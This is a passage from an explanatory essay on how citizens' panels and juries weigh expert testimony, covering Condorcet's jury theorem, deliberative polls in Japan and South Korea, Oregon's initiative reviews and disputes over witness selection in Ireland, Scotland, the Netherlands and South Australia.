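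Hans points out that other studies have found benefits from notes and questions, and this trial lasted only about an hour and had just two experts. Only 22% of the jurors who were allowed to submit questions did so. Notes should be more useful to an assembly whose members have to remember in March what a doctor told them in January.

A checklist helps by dividing one large decision into smaller ones. The Delaware checklist began with whether the two DNA sequences matched, then moved to which expert had correctly calculated how rare the sequence was, and only later to how likely it was that the hairs were the defendant's. A panel that answered such questions separately would also record where its members disagreed, unlike a panel that took a single vote on a policy.

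Tutorials before the testimony look promising, but few researchers have tested them. A small study found that a video tutorial on patents greatly increased jurors' knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the video presented the patent office's point of view and might bias the jury. Any introduction to a disputed subject could draw the same objection. Diamond also suggests having opposing experts testify one after the other, because in an ordinary trial they may testify days or weeks apart.

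### How a citizens' panel differs from a jury

Unlike the people in these experiments, members of a citizens' panel usually have days or months rather than an hour or two, and they can often question experts face to face, return to a point that confused them and ask for another witness. No experiment described here tested whether that much time would help laypeople spot a confound. Kovera is not surprised that brief instruction has achieved little, since many doctoral programmes in psychology give their students semester-long courses in research methods.

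Courts have safeguards that panels usually lack. A judge can exclude unsound testimony, even if judges are not very good at recognising it. Courts also try to screen out jurors with fixed opinions. A panel is meant to resemble the public, so motivated reasoning is harder to keep out.

A jury's task also differs from a panel's. A jury usually decides what happened in one case, such as whether a particular man robbed a bank. We can therefore learn most from mock-jury research about how a panel would handle a dispute over facts, much less about how it would handle forecasts, and almost nothing about whether its values are sound.

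Courts also have a rule for when jurors can't tell which expert is right. In a criminal trial, if the case depends on the disputed point, they should acquit, because the prosecution has to prove guilt. A panel considering a pesticide has no such rule unless its organisers supply one. Members who doubt both toxicologists may fall back on the opinion they arrived with, or on their own sense of whether it is worse to ban a safe product or permit a dangerous one.

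## Whether hearing both sides and discussing them improves a panel's judgment

A panel has an advantage over a single member who can't tell which toxicologist is right. Its members' mistakes may cancel out when they vote, and those who followed the evidence can explain it to the others. Researchers have little direct evidence of either effect in real panels because they have rarely measured whether the panel was right.

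Studies of citizens' assemblies and lay panels most often measure opinion change, which is how far members' views on a policy move between surveys. Some measure knowledge gain, which is the increase in members' correct answers to factual questions, usually ones covered in the briefing material. Few measure panel accuracy, or whether the panel's judgments are correct. Neither opinion change nor knowledge gain establishes accuracy, because a panel can change its opinion for the worse, and members can learn dozens of undisputed facts and still believe the wrong expert.

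### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for large panels goes back to the jury theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and members make their mistakes independently, so one member's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

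With three members who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, although no single member does better than 60%. For any odd number of members n,

P(majority right) = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k greater than n/2,

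where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. A majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

By the same formula, adding members makes a panel less accurate if each member is more often wrong than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a fluent witness is defending a bad study, a panel of 11 reaches the right answer about 25% of the time and a panel of 101 about 2%.

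Independence matters just as much. Suppose each member is still right 60% of the time, but on half of all questions the members share a single judgement, perhaps because they all believe the same witness. On those questions the panel is no better than one person. Its overall accuracy is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × P(majority right when members judge independently).

The last probability cannot exceed 1, so the panel's accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many people sit on it.

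| Members | One member | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, independent | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Right 40% of the time, independent | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| Right 60% of the time, one shared judgement on half of the questions | 60% | 68% | 79% |

### Why a shared hearing produces shared errors

Secret ballots do not make votes independent in Condorcet's sense. The Irish members voted in booths and could not copy each other, but they had all heard Murray's forecast of what would happen if voters deleted Article 40.3.3, so any error in it could have misled them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes. Its examples include witness reports, shared concepts and a hot or noisy room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the last common cause of jurors' votes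 is often the body of evidence they have all observed. Adding jurors can make the group more likely to interpret that evidence sensibly, but it cannot supply missing evidence.

Suppose, slightly more realistically, that 80% of hearings are informative and give each member a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, while the other 20% are misleading and give each member only a 20% chance. Averaged over all hearings, each member is right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's example. But a panel of 101 is right in practically every informative hearing and wrong in practically every misleading one, so its accuracy is about 80%. Organisers would not noticeably improve that by adding another thousand members, but halving the share of misleading hearings would raise it to about 90%.

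The best argument for hearing both sides is that an opposing witness can make a misleading hearing informative by supplying an omitted fact or exposing a bad comparison. Such a witness would have helped the jury that heard nobody explain how variable asbestosis is. The Danish gene therapy panel might not have benefited, because another witness from the same circle would probably have repeated the incomplete answer about patents. An opposing witness can also do harm by persuading members to doubt sound evidence.

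Discussion reduces independence too, since members come to rely on the same facts and arguments. But it also gives each member more information to judge by. Suppose 11 people who judge independently are each right 60% of the time, and discussion raises this to 70% but makes them share one judgement on half of the questions. The majority's accuracy rises from 75% to 81%. For 101 people, the same change lowers it from 98% to 85%. However, the 98% figure assumes that members judge independently before they talk, and people who have sat through the same hearing don't, so a real assembly has less to lose from discussion.

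### Group estimates at a public event

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, measured how discussion affected the accuracy of people's estimates. A speaker on stage asked an audience of 5,180 people to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. The audience then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

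The main analysis used 280 groups with complete answers. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups produced 49% less error than averaging all 1,400 first guesses. Individuals' error also fell by about 31% after talking. On questions people had not discussed, a second attempt reduced the error of the averaged guesses by less than 3%, so the benefit came from the conversation and not simply from thinking again.

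However, a single group did no better than the average of its five members' first guesses. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but increased the differences between groups. The groups therefore made different errors, which partly cancelled when their estimates were averaged. A government that convened one panel would miss most of this benefit, and would do better to convene several that deliberated separately, or at least to collect a separate estimate from each table of an assembly.

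In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments, and less by averaging their guesses or following whoever sounded most confident. People may not know how their group reached its answer, but none of seven simple rules for combining the first guesses was as accurate as the groups' agreed answers.

The experiment did measure accuracy, but on questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and the audience had not heard witnesses who could have misled them all in the same way. The tables of an assembly have all heard the same speakers, so their errors would be more alike and averaging would remove fewer of them. Averaging also needs a number, such as the cost of a motorway, and can't settle whether a motorway is worth having. In the mock trial over PCBs, where jurors had to choose between two experts, fewer than half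 of the juries agreed on the accurate verdict. Researchers who study AI debate have also begun to use small groups as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used groups of three or four people.

### When members change their minds

In *When Does Deliberation Begin*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that much deliberation happens inside people's heads, as they listen and weigh what they have heard.

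This was one jury, and the order of the phases may explain part of the result. Jurors who have already changed their minds have less reason to do so again, and discussion may strengthen or clarify a new opinion without showing up as a change. The finding also concerns attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the jurors' views were more accurate after the information phase.

Deliberative polls, the before-and-after surveys that Anderson points to, make it easier to see when people change their views. James Fishkin designed the format. Participants study briefing material before they meet, and they don't have to agree on a report or a verdict.

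Japan's government held one in 2012 on how much nuclear power the country should use by 2030. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, its 285 participants answered the same survey before receiving the briefing material, after reading it and after the forum. Support for using no nuclear power was 32.6% in the first survey and had risen by the second, before the participants met. This suggests that reading changed some opinions before any discussion at the forum, which fits the Australian result, although participants may also have talked to their families or followed the news.

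Some organisers also test what participants have learned. In 2020, South Korea consulted citizens about what to do with spent nuclear fuel and surveyed them four times. The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"* reports that correct answers to questions about energy imports rose from 48.2% in the first survey to 68.5% in the last. The participants learned something, though nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. They had also seen the questions before, which gave them an advantage over most learners because they knew what to look for in the briefing.

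Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics*, say that briefing materials and contact with experts explain much of what participants learn, which is good if the materials are accurate. But experts at a hearing are unlikely to dispute how much energy a country imports, which is a matter of record, like the undisputed facts on which the Delaware mock jurors did well. A knowledge gain of 20 percentage points shows that participants paid attention, but it gives little evidence of whether they could have chosen correctly between two geologists who disagreed about a disposal site.

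### South Korea's panel on two nuclear reactors

Korea's best-known deliberative poll took place three years earlier, after President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 promising a country without nuclear power. He halted construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were already 28.8% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion. The halt met strong opposition. In July, Moon's cabinet handed the question of whether to finish the reactors to a process run by a nine-member committee.

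According to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*, the committee first interviewed 20,006 people by telephone. Participedia records that 5,981 of them were interested in taking part. The committee randomly selected 500 of these, in proportions that reflected gender, age and whether people supported the reactors, opposed them or were undecided. Of the 500, 478 attended an orientation on 16 September, and 471 stayed to the end.

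At the end of September, participants received a 70-page book in which the committee explained the process and the science, and each of the two camps wrote a chapter. Half of the copies printed the camps' chapters in reverse order, so that neither side always came first. Nuclear experts checked the numerical claims but not the other arguments. Participants could also watch 11 video lectures, one about the process and five from each side, and send questions to experts from both camps.

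They met in Cheonan from 13 to 15 October for four sessions, which covered the general arguments, safety and the environment, the economy, and final considerations. In each session the camps gave presentations and participants talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten. Each group then asked each camp one question. The camp had two minutes to answer, its opponents had two minutes to rebut, and the first camp had one minute to respond.

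These timed exchanges resemble the adversarial hearing that Pamuk wants, but they involved too many people for the time available. With about 50 groups, a full exchange on every question would have taken around eight hours per session, so the organisers must have combined or dropped most of the questions. Participants complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to speak, and that they spent much of it drafting their group's question.

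In the final survey, 59.5% supported finishing the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. The committee's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, said participants had become increasingly convinced that construction should resume, especially those in their 20s and 30s (Jung, 2017, The Korea Times). But the panel did not simply adopt the industry's position. According to Power Magazine, 53.2% wanted to reduce the country's long-term reliance on nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to maintain it and 9.7% wanted to increase it. Wanting to finish two reactors that have already cost $1.4 billion is consistent with wanting fewer reactors in future.

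Moon accepted the result on 22 October, although it reversed his decision. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he asked supporters of his pledge to respect the result too. This is good evidence that a panel can resolve a political conflict. But Hwang, in *Public deliberation in Korean society*, finds flaws in how representative and inclusive the process was and in how it built a consensus.

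All of these figures measure opinion. Nobody has a correct answer to compare the 59.5% with, because whether to finish a reactor depends on facts about its safety and cost, forecasts of electricity demand, and judgements about how much risk is acceptable. The change of opinion is also hard to attribute to the hearing, because Korean television broadcast debates between academics during the same weeks, and people who never went to Cheonan may have changed their minds too. A control group, surveyed at the same times but not invited to take part, would help to separate the effect of the hearing from that of the broadcasts.

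Matsui's (2020) comparison of the Korean and Japanese polls is a further reason not to treat opinion change as progress towards a correct answer. In Japan, the year after the Fukushima disaster, support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. In Korea, support grew both for finishing the two reactors and for phasing out nuclear power later. Both groups may have judged well, since the questions and circumstances differed. But the Korean vote on the reactors is evidence against concluding from the Japanese result that informed citizens reject nuclear power.

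Korean institutions have continued to use the format. In 2024, a panel of 492 people considered pensions. Over three surveys, support for a plan to pay higher pensions rose from 36.9% to 56.0%, while support for a plan to protect the fund's finances fell only from 44.8% to 42.6%. The Asia Business Daily's *Pension Contribution Upper Age Limit Raised to 64 'Overwhelming'* describes this as a shift from the financial plan to higher pensions, but the share who chose neither fell from about 18% to about 1%, so most of the net change seems to have come from people making up their minds rather than switching sides. In 2026, 312 citizens deliberated about climate targets, and Bizhankook reports that they too changed their views over successive surveys, towards stronger targets.

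### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

The best evidence about panel accuracy comes from Oregon, whose panels have to write down factual claims that other people can check. Oregon citizens can put proposed laws, called measures, to a statewide vote. In 2009 the legislature authorised a trial of the Citizens' Initiative Review, the scheme that Warren and Gastil discuss, and in 2011 it made the scheme permanent. The original law required 18 to 24 registered voters, chosen to represent the electorate, to meet for five days in a row (Gastil and Knobloch 2010, *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*). A nonprofit, Healthy Democracy, ran the panels.

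Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews*, describe the panel's week. On Monday the panel learned about the process and the measure. On Tuesday it heard from the campaigns for and against, including their rebuttals. On Wednesday it questioned witnesses it had chosen and held small-group discussions. On Thursday the campaigns returned, and the panel began drafting its key findings. In 2010, each key finding had needed at least 14 of the 24 members to support it as both relevant and accurate. On Friday the members wrote the arguments for and against and reviewed the whole page before it went into the voters' pamphlet.

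The 2012 panels provide some evidence of opinion change. On the panel for Measure 85, which would give certain corporate tax refunds to schools instead of the companies, 19 of the 24 members said they had been undecided at the start, and 20 supported the measure by the end. On the panel for Measure 82, which concerned privately owned casinos, half the members had begun undecided. Of the 12 who already had an opinion, three went from support to opposition and one became undecided. The researchers asked about members' original opinions only at the end of the week, because they feared that asking earlier would make people stick to their answers, so some members may have remembered themselves as more open-minded than they were.

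Researchers have measured knowledge gain too, but among voters who read the statements. The Democracy Fund, a foundation that paid for some of this research, describes an online survey in which voters judged whether ten factual claims about a measure were true or false. Voters who had been shown a panel's statement did better than those who had been shown nothing. *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) reports that the average gain from reading one of the 2014 statements was larger than the difference in knowledge between voters with a high school education and those with a college degree. However, a statement can improve voters' knowledge only if its claims are right.

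### Checking the Oregon statements

Gastil and his colleagues checked those claims for nine panels held between 2010 and 2014, including trials in Colorado and Phoenix, Arizona. They compared the substantive sentences in each statement with the text of the measure, the information the panel had received, and other public facts and law. The accuracy score is the percentage of sentences in which they found no problem.

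| Year and proposal | Panel's vote | Public's vote | Accuracy of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, longer minimum sentences | 21–3 against | 57% for | 100% |
| 2010, supply of medical marijuana | 13–11 for | 56% against | 100% |
| 2012, corporate tax refunds for schools | 19–5 for | 60% for | 100% |
| 2012, private casinos | 17–7 against | 71% against | 96.6% |
| 2014, county ban on genetically modified crops | 14–6 for | 66% for | 97.5% |
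| 2014, open primary elections | 14–5 against | 68% against | 100% |
| 2014, labels on genetically modified food (Oregon) | 11–9 against | 51% against | 91.3% |
| 2014, labels on genetically modified food (Colorado) | 11–9 for | 66% against | 100% |
| 2014, Phoenix pension reform | 11–8 against | 57% against | 96.9% |

The average was 98%. Three statements contained a factual or legal error. The casino panel wrote that 25 cents of every dollar of casino revenue would go to the state lottery, but the measure set the share at 20 cents. The Oregon labelling panel wrongly wrote that the measure would require labels on foods that were not genetically modified. The county panel warned that citizens could file "frivolous" lawsuits against farmers, but in law that word means lawsuits with no legal basis, which the measure did not authorise. The researchers also marked down two sentences for recommending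 a policy instead of stating a fact.

This is a good record for two dozen people working to a deadline, and much better than that of mock jurors who had to recognise a confound. But the tasks were very different. An Oregon panel can leave out any claim its members cannot agree on, and it can hedge the rest. Knobloch and colleagues noted that the 2012 findings often used phrases such as "could" and "would likely". A panel that had to say which of two experts was right could not leave out the disputed claim or hedge its answer in this way.

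The score also depends on what the researchers could check. They could settle a figure about casino revenue by comparing it with the measure. The sentencing panel's majority made a claim about criminology, that longer mandatory sentences have little or no deterrent effect, according to the Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021). Their statement scored 100%, which means the researchers found no conflict with the evidence presented or with public information. A panel of criminologists who had read the whole literature would be a more demanding judge. They might also have noticed important omissions, which don't lower a score based on the sentences the statement contains.

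The check was only partly independent. The researchers worked at universities, and their main funding came from the National Science Foundation. But Gastil had been among the first to propose panels of this kind. They wrote the report for the Democracy Fund, which had also given Healthy Democracy money to expand the reviews, and Healthy Democracy commented on a draft. The researchers did publish unwelcome results, including the error about casino revenue, but their 2012 evaluation had missed that error, so an unconnected team might find more.

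The two panels on food labels show that an accurate statement tells us little about the recommendation that goes with it. Some of the same campaigners spoke to both panels, yet Oregon's members voted 11–9 against labels and Colorado's voted 11–9 in favour. The Colorado statement had no errors, and the panel's majority disagreed with two thirds of the state's voters. Neither vote was decisive, since 20 coin tosses would split 11–9 or closer about half of the time. The proposals were also for different states, and how much shoppers' right to know matters is partly a question of values, so the opposite votes don't prove that either panel misjudged the evidence.

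### How changes in the Oregon procedure affected the panels

Healthy Democracy changed the procedure in 2014, partly to save money, and the changes give some idea of which parts of a hearing help. Campaigners for the two sides sat together and could answer each other directly, which Gastil and colleagues think made it easier for members to compare their arguments. Members also began by matching opposing claims from the two sides and finding where they conflicted, then based their questions on those conflicts.

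Other changes seem to have been harmful. The organisers left some small groups on the open-primary panel without a facilitator, and in some of these a few members took over the conversation. In Condorcet's terms, such a group has fewer independent judgements than members. The panels also met for four days instead of five. On the Oregon labelling panel, which produced the least accurate statement, members were often confused about what they were voting on and had to stay late to finish the text.

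The most important change was probably the loss of most of the neutral witnesses. In 2010 and 2012, these witnesses confirmed or corrected what the campaigners said, and sometimes told the panel that nobody could predict a measure's effects precisely. In 2014, a few members said for the first time that they had not learned enough to make a good decision. The statements were on average 99.2% accurate in 2010 and 2012 and 97.1% accurate in 2014. With only nine statements and so many changes at once, this difference could easily be due to something else. The 2014 proposals on genetic modification and pensions, for example, were more technical.

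Campaigners were a poor substitute for neutral witnesses because they had come to win. Knobloch, one of the evaluators, wrote that campaigners were not always prepared for sustained discussion. She also wrote that members needed a short lesson in interpreting scientific and statistical results to sort out the campaigners' conflicting claims. Members were often frustrated when campaigners avoided their questions. But Healthy Democracy had found neutral witnesses expensive to identify and recruit, and the campaigns sometimes disputed their neutrality.

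## Who chooses the witnesses and the evidence

Healthy Democracy's trouble in finding neutral witnesses matters because a panel can judge only the evidence it is given. The choice of witnesses can decide the result even if every witness is honest and accurate. Suppose a panel is considering a pesticide that raises wheat yields but kills bees. It would probably recommend the pesticide if it heard only from agronomists about the yields, and reject it if it heard only from beekeepers about the losses, even if it judged everything it heard correctly. Whoever chooses the witnesses therefore has some power over the recommendation, and may use it without noticing.

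### Ways to draw up a list

The officials who commission a panel usually choose its speakers. Carson and Schecter, in *Choosing Expert Speakers*, see three problems with this. Officials may not know which experts a panel would find useful, their contacts may not cover the full range of opinion, and even a balanced choice will look rigged to people who distrust the officials. Carson and Schecter worked for the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian nonprofit that designs mini-publics, and had also seen other ways of choosing speakers go wrong.

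| Who chooses | Advantage | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers or officials | Quick, and somebody is answerable for the choice | They pick people they know, and the public suspects a fix | Laffoy's choice of speakers in Ireland |
| An advisory group | Members know the field | Nobody notices a gap that all the members share | The Scottish wind farm juries |
| The rival camps | Each side presents its strongest case | Other positions go unheard, and a camp can walk out | South Korea's panel on two reactors |
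| The panel | Witnesses answer the members' own questions | Members pick famous names or people they agree with | South Australia's nuclear waste jury, in part |
| An open call | Nobody is shut out | Organised groups send the most evidence | Public submissions to the Irish assembly |

In 1999, a steering committee of specialists chose the experts for an Australian consensus conference on genetically modified food. The citizens asked for an ethicist, which the committee had not thought to include. A year later, speakers from the drinks and packaging industries withdrew at the last moment from a citizens' jury on refundable deposits for bottles and cans. To keep the information balanced, the organisers told the experts who favoured deposits to stay away and assembled a library of written material instead, so the jurors could not question either side. A side that expects to do badly under questioning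 can therefore prevent it by withdrawing, unless the organisers are willing to go ahead with only the other side's experts.

An open call avoids such vetoes, and some political theorists favour hearing everyone who wants to testify. But somebody then has to decide what the panel has time for. The Irish assembly discussed a random sample of its 13,000 submissions on abortion. This gave each submission an equal chance of being discussed, but it favoured opinions that were submitted many times. If 5,000 of the submissions had been copies of one campaign letter, they would have filled about 38% of the sample.

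Panel members know what worries them but rarely know who has studied it. The Danish procedure handles this fairly well by finding experts to suit the citizens' questions. *Citizens' Jury*, a guide from South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet, recommends leaving the choice of experts to an advisory committee whose members have no interest in the outcome, and setting criteria to ensure a variety of perspectives. But disinterested people who know a controversy well are hard to find, and they may not know the best advocate for either side.

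### The Scottish wind farm juries

In the autumn and winter of 2013 to 2014, researchers held three citizens' juries in Scotland on onshore wind farms. They picked towns with different experience of wind farms. Coldstream had none nearby, developers had proposed one near Helensburgh, and Aberfeldy already had one. The juries had 47 jurors in total, and each jury met on two Saturdays.

An advisory stewarding board suggested witnesses from industry, universities and campaign groups. Each jury heard five witnesses. One gave a neutral introduction, two argued for wind farms and two argued against. The organisers wanted the same five people in every town, but few could manage three Saturdays in different parts of the country. The organisers approached 25 people to recruit seven, and one of the seven sat on the stewarding board, because nobody else could be found. All seven were men, although the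 organisers had invited several women.

The jurors therefore heard the witnesses who could give up a Saturday for expenses alone, rather than everyone the organisers had wanted, as shown on the board's list. Attending is easier for someone whose employer cares about the result, and all three witnesses who spoke in favour worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. One witness thought it unfair to set the industry's polished presentations against those of voluntary groups.

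Jurors found the neutral witness's introduction helpful but doubted that the speaker was neutral, and another witness complained that nobody was there to cross-examine the speaker. Advocates on a panel have opponents who will point out a slanted claim. Organisers who present a witness as neutral usually remove that check, so choosing the wrong neutral witness can do more harm than choosing the wrong advocate.

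The researchers interviewed the seven witnesses afterwards. All of them thought their own evidence was sound, and the advocates accused their opponents of making inaccurate or misleading claims. Three said the organisers should have screened the evidence beforehand, but none of the seven had sent their slides in advance when the organisers asked for them. Several witnesses doubted that jurors could absorb the material, but the researchers saw jurors scrutinise the witnesses' claims in questions and discussion. Most of the witnesses said they probably would not take part in such a process again, while 97% of the jurors said they would.

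The researchers compared these juries with nine other mini-publics on energy and the environment. In all nine, the organisers or an oversight panel chose at least the opening witnesses. The minimum and most common number of witnesses was five. The organisers of one electricity project approached 34 people to get seven witnesses. Women were under-represented among the witnesses in nearly every project, and people with direct experience, such as neighbours of a wind farm, seldom testified. Recruiting witnesses was often hard, but evaluations of the process were available for only two of the nine projects, so the comparison doesn't show whether this difficulty changed any panel's conclusions.

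### Who gets invited

Published reports rarely let outsiders check how witnesses were chosen. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) examined the public reports of 23 British panels on climate change held since 2019, 16 of them citizens' assemblies. Every report gave some demographic information about the citizens, but none gave any about the witnesses or explained in detail how the organisers found and chose them. The organisers may have had careful procedures that they did not publish.

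Roberts and colleagues recommend setting demographic targets for witnesses and publishing the results. They expect members of marginalised groups to participate more if they see people like themselves among the experts, and the public to find the outcome more legitimate. These are reasonable arguments about representation, but demographic variety does much less to protect a panel from factual error. Seven economists of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds may all have trained in the same methods and use the same discount rate. For a dispute over facts, organisers would need to report the witnesses' methods and schools of thought, and whether they had relied on each other's data.

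### The Irish dispute over speakers

Laffoy tried to avoid slanted evidence by choosing people who had taken no public position. The Pro Life Campaign still attacked the Irish assembly's programme during the February 2017 weekend on abortion. According to RTÉ's *Chair of Citizens' Assembly defends selection of speakers*, the campaign objected to invitations to the British Pregnancy Advisory Service and the Guttmacher Institute in New York, accusing both of having deep roots in the abortion industry. It also said the assembly had completely ignored the Eighth Amendment's benefits to Irish society.

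Laffoy defended the selection in her closing remarks that Sunday. She said members had first needed a solid grounding in the law, medicine and ethics. When speakers had ties to organisations that people associated with one side, she had asked them to describe the facts and not to argue.

That instruction addresses only part of the complaint. A speaker can follow it and still choose which facts to describe, and an organisation that provides abortions will probably know more about women who sought one than about women who were glad they had not. The campaign's point was that the amendment's benefits had been left out, and the other speakers' neutrality could not make up for that omission. The advocacy groups could raise the subject a month later, but only briefly.

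The complaint does not show that the list changed the votes. Members heard an ethicist on each side that same Sunday morning. Donal Ó Mathúna argued that appeals to women's autonomy were unfair to the unborn, who have no power, and Joan McCarthy argued that the amendment required unreasonable self-sacrifice from pregnant women. Since the later ballots were largely about values, members may have needed these arguments more than additional figures. To test the campaign's complaint, one would have to identify specific evidence that members never heard and find out whether it would have changed their minds.

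### Experts' proposals in Irish and Dutch climate policy

Experts can also influence a panel by suggesting what it might recommend. Van Beek, Mouter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy*, studied this in a Dutch online consultation and in the Irish assembly's work on climate change, which took two weekends in 2017. They read documents, watched recordings and interviewed people involved.

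In Ireland, a six-person advisory group helped to design the programme and chose most of the 15 witnesses. Nine were researchers. The other six promoted low-carbon projects, and one of them was a firefighter who had started a carbon-neutral fire station. The witnesses suggested about 60 policies. Members could add their own, but all 13 of the assembly's recommendations reflected something an expert had proposed. The assembly was more likely to recommend a policy if several experts mentioned it or if one argued for it forcefully, as a respected economist did for a carbon tax. One member recalled asking the experts to tell the assembly what to recommend, because its members were complete novices.

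This overlap is weak evidence that experts misled anyone, because their sixty suggestions probably included most of the sensible options, and a well-informed panel would have chosen from them too. But every proposal on the ballot won at least 80% support, which suggests that members and experts had made the real choices earlier, while drafting the ballot. A member of the advisory group told the researchers that the group had raised most of the recommendations, which someone who read only the results would credit to the citizens.

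In the Dutch consultation, 10,810 people used a website to set sliders for ten policies, such as a meat tax and subsidies for electric cars, and see whether the combination would cut emissions by 55% by 2030. Researchers had selected the policies with officials and outside experts, and the website presented the experts' estimates of each policy's effects as settled facts. The most common complaint, which 148 participants made, was that the choice was too limited. Participants could type in other ideas, and some proposed giving nature legal rights, but the researchers decided which ideas to include in their report.

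The Irish members could see who was advising them and question that person, whereas a Dutch participant who doubted an estimate of what a meat tax would achieve had nobody to ask. But no charming speaker could sway the Dutch participants, and their consultation reached about a hundred times as many people. Two of the study's researchers had helped create the Dutch consultation, which gave them good access to the design process and perhaps some attachment to the method, though they criticise it quite freely.

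Van Beek and colleagues conclude that climate policy needs so much technical knowledge that experts will inevitably steer the results, and suggest asking citizens about their normative views instead. EP Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly* describes a similar approach at a later assembly, where organisers asked the 175 members what they considered fair and what mattered to them. The final report included only value statements that at least 75% of members supported. This reduces the experts' control over the recommendations, but the government still has to decide which policy satisfies a statement such as "polluters should pay".

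### South Australia's jury on nuclear waste

South Australia's government asked citizens to judge a much more technical proposal in 2016, and let them help choose the witnesses. That May, a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) had recommended that the state store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste as a business. The plan was to import 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, according to *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, an article by Green, an editor who opposed the plan. The commission thought the state could earn about A$100 billion.

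Premier Jay Weatherill's government paid for two citizens' juries. According to Participedia, newDemocracy designed them and DemocracyCo facilitated the first. The first jury, of 52 people, met in June and July and decided which parts of the commission's report the whole state should discuss. Lyn Carson, newDemocracy's research director, reviewed the project afterwards in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (2017) and reported that both the jurors and the government were very satisfied with this stage.

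After more than 200 public information sessions, a much larger jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November to consider under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the opportunity to take foreign nuclear waste. Carson counts 328 members, although press reports usually gave 350. The jurors heard from more than 100 witnesses, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*.

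#### How the jury chose its witnesses

Haydon Manning, a political scientist who testified, gives the fullest account of how the witnesses were chosen in *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (2016). He writes that a reference group of 12 organisations drew up 160 names. Five of the organisations, including Friends of the Earth and a trade union body, opposed the plan, and only a couple supported it. Jurors took home a booklet of short biographies after the first day. Late on the second day they could suggest more people, and the organisers stuck another 40 names on a wall without biographies. Each juror then placed five stickers beside the names of the people they wanted to hear, and some put all five on one person.

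A vote like this gives a small organised group a lot of influence. The 328 jurors had 1,640 stickers for 200 names, or about eight per name. If 16 jurors had agreed to support the same five people, and everybody else had spread their stickers evenly, each of the five would have received about 24. Well-known names would have attracted extra stickers, so the advantage was probably smaller, but 5% of the jurors might still have filled most of a panel. Manning had heard that some jurors seemed to have gamed the vote to pick opponents of the plan, though he does not say how many.

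DemocracyCo then added three witnesses of its own. In InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016), juror Brett Aylen, an architect, said he felt "a little bit manipulated" and would have found the additions more acceptable if the facilitators had said beforehand that they might make them. Another juror, Diana Mieglich, was comfortable with the additions but noticed other gaps, such as constitutional law. Emma Lawson, who led DemocracyCo, replied that jurors had written questions about the financial modelling, regulation and the effects of radiation on health, but had not then voted for witnesses who could answer them.

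Lawson had a good reason to intervene, because a jury cannot judge a financial model that nobody explains. But she applied the rule after seeing the result of the vote, and at least one of the additions supported the plan. To a juror who already suspected the government, this would have looked like an attempt to correct a vote that had gone the wrong way.

#### The dispute over the business case

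The economics panel met on 29 October. Its four elected members all opposed the plan, and DemocracyCo added Tim Johnson, who had managed the business case for the royal commission at the consultancy Jacobs. One of the four, the economist Richard Blandy, described the session in *Clear-headed citizens' jury refused to be dazzled* (Blandy, 2016).

Blandy told jurors that no global market for high-level waste existed, so the price in the forecast was a guess, and that the commission's figures included cases in which the project lost money. Richard Denniss, chief economist at a think tank, said the forecast exaggerated both the price and the volume of waste. He added that large profits would attract competing countries, and asked why the mining company BHP was not already investing. Barbara Pocock, another economist, pointed out that the projected cost of A$145 billion would pay for 70 new Royal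 Adelaide Hospitals. The plan was 20 times the size of Finland's waste project. Mark Diesendorf, an environmental scientist, warned of huge financial risks. Johnson defended the analysis, and jurors directed most of their questions to him.

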